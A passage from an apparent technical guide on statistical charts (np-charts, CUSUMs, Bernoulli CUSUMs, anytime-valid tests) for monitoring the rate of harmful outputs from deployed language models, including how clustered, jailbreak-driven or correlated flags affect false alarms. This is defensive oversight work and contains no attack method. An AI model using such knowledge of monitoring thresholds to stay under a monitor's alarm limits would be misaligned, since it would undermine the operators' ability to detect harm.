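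Reichherzer and colleagues estimate a rare failure rate before release using fewer responses than direct measurement needs. They make a fine-tuned model fail more often by reversing the change that safety training made and then pushing further in the same direction, past the model as it was before that training. They measure failures in the altered model and extrapolate back to the rate in the fine-tuned model. The method requires access to the model before and after safety training. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish one failure in 1,000 responses from one in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling of the rate.

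### Alerts for a single catastrophic output

Some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, are so dangerous that a single one requires action. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a test on 1 million would probably miss. If a product sent 1 million responses a day and one in 10 million was catastrophic, users would receive a catastrophic one about every 10 days. A random daily batch of 10,000 responses would include one about every 1,000 days.

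Even then, the chart would probably not signal, because the catastrophic response would add only one flag to the day's count, and a count of 7 instead of 6 is well within the limits. The operator should also investigate such a response without waiting for evidence that the rate has changed, because it needs investigation even if the rate is the same.

These outputs need a separate alert that checks all traffic and immediately sends each suspected case to a person. A small classifier can make the first pass. The one in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* took 1.19 milliseconds per case, so it could check a million responses in about 20 minutes on one processor. But it was built to detect agents that wrongly reported success, and when it flagged a tenth of cases, half of those flags were false alarms. A catastrophic-output alert would need its own classifier and probably a stronger grader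 to check what it flagged. If the two together wrongly flagged one safe response in 100,000, a million responses a day would produce about ten false alerts, few enough for reviewers to read every one.

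## Charts that add up evidence over several batches

Unlike a single catastrophic output, a moderate rise in the flag rate does not look alarming on any one day. An np-chart can miss such a rise because it compares each batch with the limits separately. Suppose the daily count in the running example rose from around 6 flags to exactly 9 and stayed there. With a trigger of 14, the chart would never signal, even though ten such days would contain 90 flags instead of the 60 expected at the baseline rate. An unchanged model would produce 90 or more in only about one ten-day period in 5,000.

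An operator can use this evidence by adding a rule about runs of points, plotting a cumulative sum of the counts, or updating the chart after every output instead of after every batch.

### Run rules

Engineers at Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing company, drew up a set of extra signals for control charts. *Western Electric rules* lists eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre line as one of these signals. A steady count of 9 would trigger it on the eighth day.

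The rule also produces false alarms. If each point had an even chance of falling above the centre line, a run of eight above it would take about 510 points on average. In the running example, the centre line is at 6 and about 16% of batches from an unchanged model have exactly 6 flags, so the operator has to decide how to treat them. The rule gives a false alarm about every 2,860 batches if a count of 6 breaks the run, and about every 250 if it extends the run.

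Adding the stricter version to the trigger of 14 shortens the average interval between false alarms from 276 batches to 253, while adding the looser one shortens it to 134. The stricter version also cuts the average time to detect a 1.5-fold rise from 13.5 days to 10.5, which is worth a few extra false alarms. Runs below the line can reveal a fall in flags, since eight counts in a row below 6 would occur by chance only about once in 1,160 batches.

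Adding more rules is less attractive because it can cause many more false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports that the Western Electric rules greatly shorten the average run before a false alarm. *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis* compared three sets of rules on simulated data and concluded that one was of questionable value because it gave so many false positives.

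Even a single run rule discards information. A count of 7 adds as much to a run as a count of 13, and one day with 5 flags ends a run of seven high days.

### A cumulative sum of batch counts

A CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference value k:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + X_t − k)

Here X_t is the number of flags in batch t, and the total starts at zero. The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold h.

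The reference value comes from comparing two explanations of each count. Let μ0 be the expected count at baseline and μ1 the expected count after a rise that the operator wants to detect. When flags are rare, the Poisson distribution is a close approximation to the binomial, and it gives a count of X the probability e^(−μ) × μ^X / X!. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of X after the rise divided by its probability at baseline, is therefore

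(μ1/μ0)^X × e^(−(μ1 − μ0))

Its logarithm is X × ln(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0). Dividing by ln(μ1/μ0) leaves X − k, with

k = (μ1 − μ0) / ln(μ1/μ0)

For a rise from 6 to 12, k is 6/ln 2, or about 8.66, so a count of 9 or more is evidence for the doubling and 8 or fewer is evidence against it. Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the total combines the evidence from successive days. Each extra unit in the total doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of a rise.

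The total cannot fall below zero because a rise in flagged outputs could begin on any day. Without this limit, three quiet months would build up a large negative total, which a real rise would have to cancel before the chart could signal.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a version for counts that J. M. Lucas published in 1985. Lucas rounded k to the nearest whole number, so that a person could do the sums by hand. With k = 9 and a threshold of 6, ten days might look like this:

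| Day | Flags | Flags minus 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 6 |

The CUSUM signals on day 10, although no count comes near 14. The run rule could signal on day 11 at the earliest, because day 10 is only the seventh day in a row above the centre line.

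The total also shows roughly when the rise began and how large it is. It last rose above zero on day 6, so the rise probably began around then. The average count over the five days since then is k plus the final total divided by five, or 9 + 6/5 = 10.2. As an estimate of the new level, this tends to be too high, because the chart signals after a stretch of unusually high counts.

The threshold of 6 comes from a calculation that treats each possible total as a state and works out the chance of moving from one to another. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents an R function that does this with Lucas's algorithm. The table compares the resulting chart with two versions of the np-chart, one with the stricter run rule and one without. Each figure is the average number of daily batches until a signal when the run and the total both start from zero.

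| Expected flags per day | np-chart, trigger of 14 | np-chart with run rule | CUSUM, k = 9, threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (false alarm) | 276 | 253 | 390 |
| 7.5 | 46 | 35 | 38 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the plain np-chart and detects a 1.5-fold rise about four days sooner. It detects a doubling only half a day sooner, and it is no faster at detecting a tripling.

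Lucas's chart signals when the total reaches the threshold, but some software signals only when the total exceeds it. Knoth's examples subtract 1 from the threshold to reproduce Lucas's figures. An operator who overlooked this difference would in effect have a threshold of 7. The average interval between false alarms would then be about 830 batches instead of 390, and real rises would take longer to detect.

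A CUSUM works best for the size of rise used to choose k. With k = 9, a count of exactly 9 every day would add nothing to the total, but real counts vary, so the chart still detects an average of 9 in about nine days. An operator mainly concerned about 1.5-fold rises would use k = 3/ln 1.5, or about 7.4, with a higher threshold to limit false alarms. A second total can detect falls by adding up how far counts drop below a lower reference value, which is about 4.3 for a halving.

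The textbook also compares a CUSUM tuned to small rises with a c-chart, for an expected count of 4. The c-chart's limits for such counts are nearly the same as an np-chart's. The CUSUM took 9.7 samples to detect a rise to 6, compared with 23.5 for the c-chart, but was slightly slower to detect a rise to 10, at 2.6 samples compared with 2.4. It gave a false alarm every 422 samples, compared with every 352 for the c-chart.

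The same chapter has data from a Motorola factory on how often test wires broke at a particular point. The CUSUM signalled at the tenth sample and the c-chart at the fourteenth. A CUSUM with a head start, which begins at half the threshold instead of zero, signalled at the eighth. The head start is useful after a repair, when the operator wants to know quickly if the repair failed. In the running example, the total would restart at 3 after a rollback.

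Adding up counts also adds up any error in the baseline. If the true expected count were 7.5 when the operator had estimated 6, the CUSUM would give a false alarm every 38 days and the np-chart every 46. The CUSUM would lose more of its intended run length than the np-chart, although an error this large would be extreme for a 20-batch baseline. Dependence between batches causes a similar problem, because several high days can follow one another without any lasting change.

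### Keeping the chart readable

The CUSUM total is harder to read than a count of flags. Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared four charts for detecting unnecessary bone scans among prostate cancer patients (*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*). They simulated a practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter, where the rate of unnecessary scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%, and set every chart to have a 10% chance of a false signal over five years.

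| Chart | Average quarters to a signal |
|---|---|
| p-chart | 23.0 |
| CUSUM on quarterly results | 7.2 |
| CUSUM updated after each patient | 6.7 |
| EWMA | 5.5 |

The p-chart did so badly partly because the practice had only about 1.5 unnecessary scans a quarter at baseline. An np-chart with 6 expected flags a day is at much less of a disadvantage. Inadomi and colleagues found the p-chart the easiest to interpret and the two CUSUMs the hardest.

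They recommended the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which was the second easiest. It plots z_t = λX_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}, where λ is the weight given to the latest batch, such as 0.2. In the running example, the line would stay near 6 and drift towards 9 after a 1.5-fold rise, so a reader could still interpret it as flags per day. Its advantage over the CUSUMs in this simulation may not hold in other settings, since Inadomi and colleagues cite earlier work that found only modest differences between the two methods.

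### Charts for very rare flags

OpenAI measured a rate of 3.7 flags per 100,000 responses for self-harm. At that rate, most daily batches of 10,000 responses contain no flags. In *A Review and perspective on surveillance of Bernoulli processes*, Szarka and Woodall (2011) conclude that standard binomial charts are "no longer useful" when the probability of a failure is very small. Here too, the expected number of flags per batch matters more than the rate.

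The Bernoulli CUSUM updates a score after every graded output instead of after each batch. It subtracts a small amount for an unflagged output and adds a much larger amount for a flagged one, and the score cannot fall below zero. A closely related version, the geometric CUSUM, updates only when a flag occurs, using the number of unflagged outputs since the previous flag. With matching thresholds, both charts signal at the same flag.

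Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, provides tables for choosing k and h. The tables assume an average gap of 1 between events, and Bourke shows that multiplying both values by the actual average gap works well for failure rates up to about 0.5%. In the running example there are about 1,666 unflagged outputs between flags. For detecting a doubling, one of Bourke's designs has k = 0.716 and h = 6.1332, which become 1,192 and 10,216. Updated output by output, the chart works as follows:

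- Each unflagged output subtracts 1 from the score, unless the score is already zero.
- Each flag adds 1,192.
- The chart signals when the score reaches 11,408, which is 10,216 plus the 1,192 for the latest flag.

At the baseline rate, the score falls more between flags than it rises with each flag. If the rate doubles, the average gap between flags is about 830 outputs, so the score tends to climb. If the chart restarts with a head start, it gives a false alarm every 2,000 flags on average, which is about every 333 days at 10,000 outputs a day. It detects a doubling after an average of 26.4 flags, or 2.2 days. The np-chart with a trigger of 14 takes about 3.3 days and gives false alarms more often.

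The gain is larger for the self-harm rate. Another of Bourke's designs detects a doubling in about 17 days, compared with 26 for the daily np-chart. It gives a false alarm every 100 flags, or about every 270 days at this rate, compared with every 156 days for the np-chart. That makes it a better choice than an np-chart for a category this rare.

Bourke's values of k are slightly higher than those from the likelihood-ratio formula. The formula is best when the score starts from zero and the rate rises just after a flag. A chart that had been running for some time detected rises up to 10.5% faster with Bourke's values, but only 0.4% faster for the 2,000-flag design above. Bourke also simulated running two charts together, one tuned to a 1.5-fold rise and the other to a tripling. Each chart alone gave a false alarm every 1,000 flags, but the pair gave one every 598.

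Updating after every output helps only if the operator grades outputs as they arrive, for example by sampling a fixed share of traffic. If the grader runs only at midnight, the chart cannot signal before then. A score updated after every output also reflects changes in traffic over the day, which a daily batch averages out.

In *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008) compared methods for monitoring rare events in disease surveillance. They tested the Bernoulli CUSUM against the Sets method, which signals after several short gaps in a row, and two modified versions of the Sets method. The Bernoulli CUSUM detected increases faster in nearly all the cases they considered. They did not compare it with an np-chart.

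All these designs require a known baseline rate, which takes a long time to estimate when flags are rare. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that doesn't require one. It tests every possible date for a change by comparing the failure rates before and after it. But at a failure rate of 1%, a version designed to give a false alarm every 500 observations gave one only about every 1,000. The running example's rate is 17 times lower, so the paper's thresholds would probably be far too cautious.

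### Plotting the outputs between flags

An operator can also plot each gap instead of adding the gaps up. In the running example, a flag occurs every 1,667 outputs on average, and a cluster of short gaps suggests that the rate has risen. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* recommends such charts for anaesthesia departments because users can add a point without waiting for the end of the month. When flags are rare, the plot is also easier to read than a long row of zeros.

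The usual control limits on a chart of gaps between flagged outputs are poor at detecting rising harm. The standard deviation of the gap is almost equal to its mean, so the lower three-sigma limit is negative and no gap is short enough to signal. Morais (2019), in *ARL-unbiased geometric control charts for high-yield processes*, points out that the chart signals less often when the failure rate rises. In the paper's simulated example, the failure rate doubled after 50 gaps. The only signal after that came from an unusually long gap, which would normally suggest that the process had improved.

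Exact probability limits allow a lower limit, but a single gap still contains little evidence. Suppose the chart signals whenever three or fewer unflagged outputs separate two flags. In the running example, the chart would give a false alarm about every 69 days and take about 17 days to detect a doubling of the flag rate. An operator who likes the plot can keep it for display and use a geometric CUSUM to decide when to investigate.

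### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

An np-chart or CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if left running. An anytime-valid sequential test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most α, a probability the operator chooses, such as 5%. This limit holds however long the test runs and however often the operator checks it.

One such test multiplies together the likelihood ratios from each day. To detect a doubling in the running example, a day with X flags multiplies the product by 2^X × e^(−6). Six flags multiply it by about 0.16, and twelve multiply it by about 10. If the model has not changed, the daily factor averages 1, so the expected value of the product stays at its starting value of 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the test signals when the product reaches 20.

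In this simple form, the test is useful only for rises that begin soon after monitoring starts. The product usually shrinks on quiet days, and after 100 quiet days it would typically take about 80 days at the doubled rate to recover. The CUSUM's floor at zero prevents this, but it also removes the limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm.

The operator can instead start a separate product for each possible start date and combine them with weights that add up to 1, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for a rise starting on day t. The guarantee still holds, but later dates get less weight, so detecting a later rise takes more evidence. With these weights, the test would take roughly six days to detect a doubling that began on day 100 and roughly eight if it began on day 1,000. The CUSUM takes 2.6 days in both cases.

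The guarantee also depends on having the right baseline. If the true expected count were 6.6 instead of 6, the daily factor would average about 1.8, and the 5% limit would no longer hold.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found a similar delay when it tested monitors on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. Two monitors based on sequential tests raised alarms later than a simple calibrated threshold, although they caught more wrong answers in the mathematics test. The anytime-valid version also exceeded its false-alarm limit for one model when the limit was set at 5% or 10%. These monitors checked for failures within a single output or conversation, so the size of the delay does not apply to daily counts.

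An anytime-valid test makes most sense where a false alarm would have serious consequences, such as when an alarm automatically triggers a product's withdrawal. If an alarm only prompts someone to read a few dozen responses, the extra days of undetected harm are hard to justify.

### When to keep the plain np-chart

The np-chart is the better choice if the operator is mainly worried about large, sudden changes, such as a broken filter tripling the flag rate overnight, because it detects them as quickly as the CUSUM and is simpler to run. It is also better when product managers or executives have to act on the chart, because they can see that yesterday's 15 flags exceeded the limit of 14, but would need someone to explain what a CUSUM total of 6 means.

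The operator can also use both an np-chart and a CUSUM, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* says quality engineers often do. With k = 9 and a threshold of 6, any day with 15 or more flags triggers the CUSUM, even if its total was zero the day before. Adding an np-chart with a trigger of 15 to this CUSUM therefore adds no false alarms. The operator can show colleagues the daily counts and run the CUSUM in the background to detect slower rises.

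## When flagged outputs come in groups

A trigger of 14 gives a false alarm every 276 batches only if a flag on one response doesn't change the probability of a flag on any other. But flags often come in groups. A user who gets one harmful answer may ask three follow-up questions and get three more, so a single conversation adds four flags to the day's count. Grouping can make the daily counts vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, even if the average count stays the same. This extra variation is called overdispersion.

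### How outputs become related

Outputs of a language model can be related in several ways:

- Turns of one conversation share everything that the user and the model have already written.
- One user's repeated attempts share an aim, as when someone rewords a request for weapon instructions dozens of times.
- Many users may copy the same harmful prompt from a forum.
- Responses may share a system prompt or a retrieved document, such as an abusive web page that a search tool fetches for several users.
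- In a fixed prompt set, several prompts may be paraphrases of one question.
- An operator may draw several responses to a single prompt.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each probe to the model's last reply.

These links between outputs are separate from the randomness in how a model picks each word. Once the prompt is fixed, including any earlier conversation, the random choices in one response don't affect those in another. Two responses to the same prompt are still correlated across a batch, because a dangerous prompt raises the risk of both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the benchmark score on question i into x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the random part. For flags, x_i is the probability that prompt i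 produces a flagged response.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a 60% chance of producing a flagged response and all the others have none. The overall rate is 60 per 100,000, as in the running example. If the operator draws two responses to each prompt and the first is flagged, the second has a 60% chance of being flagged too. If every prompt had the same 0.06% chance, the second response's chance would still be 0.06% after the first was flagged.

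Making the model less random does not solve this. At the lowest randomness setting, a model tends to repeat the same answer, so extra responses to a prompt add almost no information. In Miller's example of a true/false test, removing the randomness triples the smallest achievable variance in the scores.

A shared feature adds variation between batches only if it differs from one batch to the next. A system prompt that never changes affects every batch alike, and so does a fixed prompt set that the operator repeats in full every day. The baseline rate already includes their effects. An edit that shifts the risk of a whole batch at once is a different problem, and Laney's chart is one way to handle it.

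All the responses also share a grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and ideology ratings, because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Grading more responses doesn't average out the error from these choices. That error matters to anyone who reports the flag rate as a measure of harm, but on an np-chart with a frozen grader, the baseline already includes it.

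### Three flags from every conversation

Suppose every flagged conversation contributes three flagged turns to its batch, and a batch contains two flagged conversations on average. The expected number of flagged turns is still 6. The number of flagged conversations, Y, approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance 2. The number of flagged turns is 3Y, so its variance is 3² × 2 = 18, three times the binomial variance of about 6.

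Five flagged conversations now produce 15 flags, which is enough to reach the trigger of 14. The probability of five or more is

P(Y ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 0.053

The chart therefore gives a false alarm about once in 19 batches instead of once in 276. With daily batches, the operator would investigate about 19 false alarms a year.

This example fits an operator that grades all its traffic or samples whole conversations. A sparse random sample of responses misses most turns of any one conversation. If the operator grades a fraction f of the day's responses, and flagged responses come in groups of size g, the variance of the flagged count is about 1 + (g − 1)f times the binomial variance. When an operator grades 10,000 responses out of a million, conversations with three flagged turns raise the variance by only 2%, but it would roughly double if the flags came from copied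 prompts that each produced 100 flagged responses in a day.

Grouping within conversations is therefore a fairly small risk for a large product that samples at random across the day. The risk is greater for a small product that grades most of its traffic, or for an operator that takes 10,000 consecutive responses.

### The design effect and how to estimate it

The factor by which grouping multiplies the variance is called the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces the idea to surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. For groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

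design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of graded responses from each group, flagged or not. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if responses in the same group are no more alike than responses from different groups, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. When flags are rare, ρ is close to the probability that a second response from a group is flagged, given that the first one is.

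If each conversation in the worked example has three turns, and either all or none of them are flagged, then m = 3 and ρ = 1, so the design effect is 3. If each conversation instead has ten graded turns, and a flagged conversation has three flagged turns, then whenever one turn is flagged, two of the other nine are too. This makes ρ 2/9, and the design effect is again 1 + 9 × 2/9 = 3.

Even a weak correlation can matter. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, groups of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and groups of 25 give 3.4. A sample made up of groups of 25 then contains about as much information as an independent sample 29% of its size.

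To estimate the design effect, the operator needs a label for each response's group, such as a conversation number. When flags are rare, a good approximation is

design effect ≈ Σx_g² / Σx_g

where x_g is the number of flags from group g in one batch, and the sums run over all groups in all baseline batches. This follows from Miller's formula for clustered standard errors, which adds a term for each pair of scores in the same group. The operator can then find ρ by subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by m − 1, using the average group size for m.

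The 20-batch baseline in the running example contained 120 flags. Suppose 60 conversations had one flag each, 15 had two and 10 had three. The sum of the squared flag counts is 60 × 1 + 15 × 4 + 10 × 9 = 210, so the design effect is 210/120 = 1.75. If conversations had four graded responses on average, ρ would be 0.75/3 = 0.25.

Anglin uses a more general method, the analysis of variance, which also works when flags are common:

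ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

MSB and MSW are the mean squares between and within groups, which standard statistical software reports.

Both estimates are unreliable when a few groups produce many of the flags. One extra conversation with 12 flags would raise the design effect in the example from 1.75 to about 2.7. An operator should therefore recalculate the design effect without the largest group to see how much it depends on that group.

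Pooling traffic with different flag rates can also inflate the estimate of ρ, because the difference between the kinds of traffic looks like similarity within groups. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, reports a design effect of 3.83 when it is calculated separately for two sets of prompts and 5.35 when the sets are pooled. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar error in repeated judgments by language models. Two reasoning models seemed to have much higher correlations than the others, but the difference disappeared when correct and incorrect responses were analyzed separately. An operator with two products whose flag rates differ should estimate ρ separately for each.

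### Evidence from language-model evaluations

Miller brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. In tests of Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3. *Who Gets Named* and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) have since measured design effects for other kinds of groups.

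| Source | What the responses in a group share | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, DROP | A passage of text | 9.3 |
| Miller, MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 3.5 |
| Miller, RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.2 |
| *Who Gets Named* | A prompt, with about 20 responses to each | 5.9 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics* | A subject, with about 859 questions in each | 1.9 (median), 31.5 (highest) |

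In *Who Gets Named*, responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but it nearly doubled the variance because the groups were so large. A document retrieved for hundreds of responses in a batch could increase the variance in the same way.

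These studies measured differences in accuracy or how often models named people, not rare harmful responses, so an operator cannot use their values of ρ, but they show that ρ varies too much to guess. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) adds that a single correlation is only an approximation when the members of some groups are much more alike than the members of others. Miller's formula avoids this problem by using the observed scores directly, which is a reason to prefer the sum of squares to an assumed ρ.

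Published safety results rarely give enough detail to calculate a design effect. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found that none reported how test results depended on one another. One was the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which described a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. It reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of those four prompts, about half of the responses went wrong, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

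*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. Each question has six versions, and the analysis resamples whole questions to calculate margins of error. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues instead calculated error bars as if every graded response were independent. This assumption is probably reasonable for turns from the same conversation, since they sampled turns at random from a very large product, but it does not account for prompts that spread among users.

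### Three remedies and their costs

An operator can sample at most one response per conversation, count affected conversations instead of flagged responses, or widen the limits. The table applies each remedy to the example with three flags per conversation. In the table, a doubling means that twice as many conversations produce flags.

| Method | Signals at | Batches between false alarms | Batches to detect a doubling |
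|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14 flags | 19 | 2.7 |
| One response per conversation | 14 flags | 276 | 3.1 |
| Count affected conversations | 7 conversations | 221 | 9.0 |
| Widen the limits | 19 flags | 221 | 9.0 |

Sampling one response per conversation is the best choice when there is enough traffic. If a random draw comes from a conversation already in the batch, the software discards it and draws another. The batch then contains 10,000 responses from 10,000 conversations and provides more information than the grouped batch for the same amount of grading. A product with only 10,000 responses a day would have to shrink its batch to do this.

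The operator can apply the same rule to users, which also removes the effect of one person's repeated attempts across several conversations. The operator then has to store a user identifier with each response, which adds a privacy risk, and someone with several accounts can still appear more than once. The rule gives heavy users less weight. If their responses are flagged more often than other users' responses, the expected count will fall, so the operator should estimate p0 from baseline batches drawn in the same way.

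Counting affected conversations or users needs no extra traffic. In the example, the expected count is 2 conversations and the upper three-sigma limit is 2 + 3√2 = 6.2, so the chart signals at 7. However, the chart takes longer to detect a change, because an expected count of 2 contains much less information than 6 independent flags. It would also miss a change within conversations. If every affected conversation began to produce six flagged responses instead of three, the count would stay at 2.

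To widen the limits, the operator multiplies the binomial standard deviation by the square root of the design effect. In the example, this gives an upper limit of 6 + 3 × 2.45 × √3 = 18.7, so the chart signals at 19. It detects a change as quickly as a chart that counts conversations, because each flagged conversation in the example adds exactly three flags. This method is the easiest to apply to batches that the operator has already graded, but detecting a doubling takes roughly three times as long as it would with independent responses.

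Widened limits are also approximate. With the baseline that gave a design effect of 1.75, the limit rises to 15.7 and the trigger to 16. If the number of groups of each size varies independently around its baseline average, the chart gives a false alarm every 135 batches on average, about twice as often as the original chart would with independent flags. High counts are more common than you would expect from the variance alone because a few large groups can occur in the same batch. A trigger of 17 gives a false alarm every 242 batches on average and takes about six batches to detect a doubling.

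Kaur also calls binomial formulas with a smaller effective sample size a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of a flag vary between groups. The operator can instead simulate the counts by drawing whole conversations at random from the baseline, with replacement, to build thousands of artificial batches. The trigger is then chosen from the counts in those batches. Anglin calls this a cluster bootstrap. It needs a baseline with many flagged conversations, because it cannot produce a larger group than the largest in the baseline.

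### A separate count for bursts

These remedies reduce false alarms by giving less weight to repeated flags from one source, but those flags may be the ones the operator most needs to see. A user who gets 40 harmful answers in an afternoon may have found a reliable way around the safeguards, and a chart that samples one response per user would count at most one of those answers.

The operator should therefore keep a second count of flags by source. For each day, it could record the largest number of flags from any one conversation, user, retrieved document or family of similar prompts. These records should cover all graded responses, before the operator removes any repeats.

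When the sample is sparse, even a few flags from one conversation are informative. Suppose a product sends a million responses a day at the baseline flag rate, and all its flags come from conversations with three flagged turns each, or about 200 such conversations a day. A 1% random sample of responses would include all three flagged turns from the same conversation about once in 5,000 days. If three flags from one conversation appear in the batch, that conversation probably contains many more, and someone should read it.

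The operator should treat copied prompts differently from repeated turns and leave them in the main count. If 1,000 people use the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), up to 1,000 of them receive harmful responses, and removing near-duplicate prompts from the batch would hide a real rise in harm. The operator can use the count by prompt family to find the cause. Counting by family requires software that groups similar prompts, and a simple text match will miss translated or heavily reworded copies.

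### When one batch resembles the next

A jailbreak can circulate for a week, so a high count on Tuesday may be more likely after a high count on Monday. This correlation between successive counts is called autocorrelation (r). Sampling one response per user within each batch does not remove it, because different users can submit the same prompt on different days.

*Controlling Correlated Processes with Binomial Marginals* (Weiß, 2007) models such counts using n units that each switch between two states, such as computers that are either free or in use. If counts from consecutive batches have a correlation of r, counts k batches apart have a correlation of r^k. Each count on its own still follows the binomial distribution, so the usual np-chart limits stay the same. In data from 15 workstations at the University of Würzburg, counts one minute apart had a correlation of about 0.96. The model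 fits a fixed prompt set, where the same prompts can fail day after day, better than fresh samples of traffic.

Under this model, the long-run share of batches that reach the trigger does not change, but false alarms bunch together. With r = 0.5 in the running example, the average wait for the first false alarm is slightly longer, and the chance that a second follows the next day is about 11%, compared with 0.4% for independent batches. An operator should therefore be careful about treating two signals in a row as strong evidence of a lasting rise.

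Autocorrelation is a bigger problem for charts that combine data from several batches. In the running example, the expected total over ten batches is 60 flags. By Weiß's formula for moving averages, r = 0.5 multiplies the variance of that total by 2.6, so a total of 90 is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected value instead of 3.9. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on monitoring the climate around museum objects and other heritage, also warns that CUSUM and EWMA charts are particularly prone to false alarms when users ignore positive autocorrelation.

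The baseline estimate of p0 is also less precise, because similar batches provide less information. At r = 0.5, 20 batches provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, simulated the effect for a chart of single measurements. They used a bootstrap designed so that only 10% of charts would give false alarms more often than intended. With a baseline of 100 values and r = 0.8, 35% of charts did so when the bootstrap assumed independence, compared with 16% when it reproduced the autocorrelation.

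The operator can estimate r by calculating the correlation between each baseline count and the next. With 20 batches, the standard error is about 0.22, so even a correlation of 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from zero. A baseline of 100 batches reduces the standard error to about 0.1. Checking the correlation between counts seven days apart can also reveal a weekly pattern.

One remedy is to predict each count from the previous one and chart the prediction errors. With r = 0.5, the prediction is 3 plus half of the previous day's count. The drawback is that the prediction soon adapts to a lasting rise. If the expected count doubled from 6 to 12, the average error would be 6 on the first day but only 3 on each later day.

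The other approach is to modify the chart. *An ARL-Unbiased Modified np-Chart for Autoregressive Binomial Counts* (Morais, Wittenberg and Cruz, 2023) presents an np-chart for counts that follow the model Weiß describes. Like Morais's earlier chart for independent counts, it sometimes signals at random when a count equals a limit, and any change in the flag rate shortens the average wait for a signal.

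The modified chart suits an operator whose daily counts are binomial but correlated. It does not correct for three flags from one conversation, because the variance of each count is then too large for the binomial model. Its random signals are as hard to explain to colleagues as those of the earlier chart. For live traffic, an ordinary np-chart with one response per user is easier to run, and the operator can investigate signals on consecutive days as a single event. An added CUSUM would need a threshold set by simulating correlated counts, because thresholds for independent batches would give too many false alarms.

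## When the risk differs between outputs or between batches

A request for a pancake recipe is far less likely to produce a flag than a request for an insulting poem, and a batch of live traffic contains both. Guides to control charts often seem to rule out such mixed batches. In *What About Charts for Count Data?*, Wheeler says the binomial model requires every item in a sample to have the same probability of failing. SPC for Excel applies the same rule to a monthly chart of on-time deliveries and considers the chart invalid if some shipments are more likely than others to arrive on time, for example because big customers get priority.

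A chatbot's outputs cannot all have the same risk of being flagged, but unequal risk does not by itself make an np-chart's limits wrong. The effect depends on how prompts get into each batch. The binomial limits are correct if the prompts are drawn at random from a stable mix, too wide if every batch uses the same prompts, and too narrow if the mix changes from day to day.

### Random draws from a stable mix

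Suppose nine in ten requests are ordinary, with a flag rate of 10 per 100,000, and one in ten are risky, with a rate of 510 per 100,000. The chance that a randomly drawn response has a flag is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0051 = 0.0006

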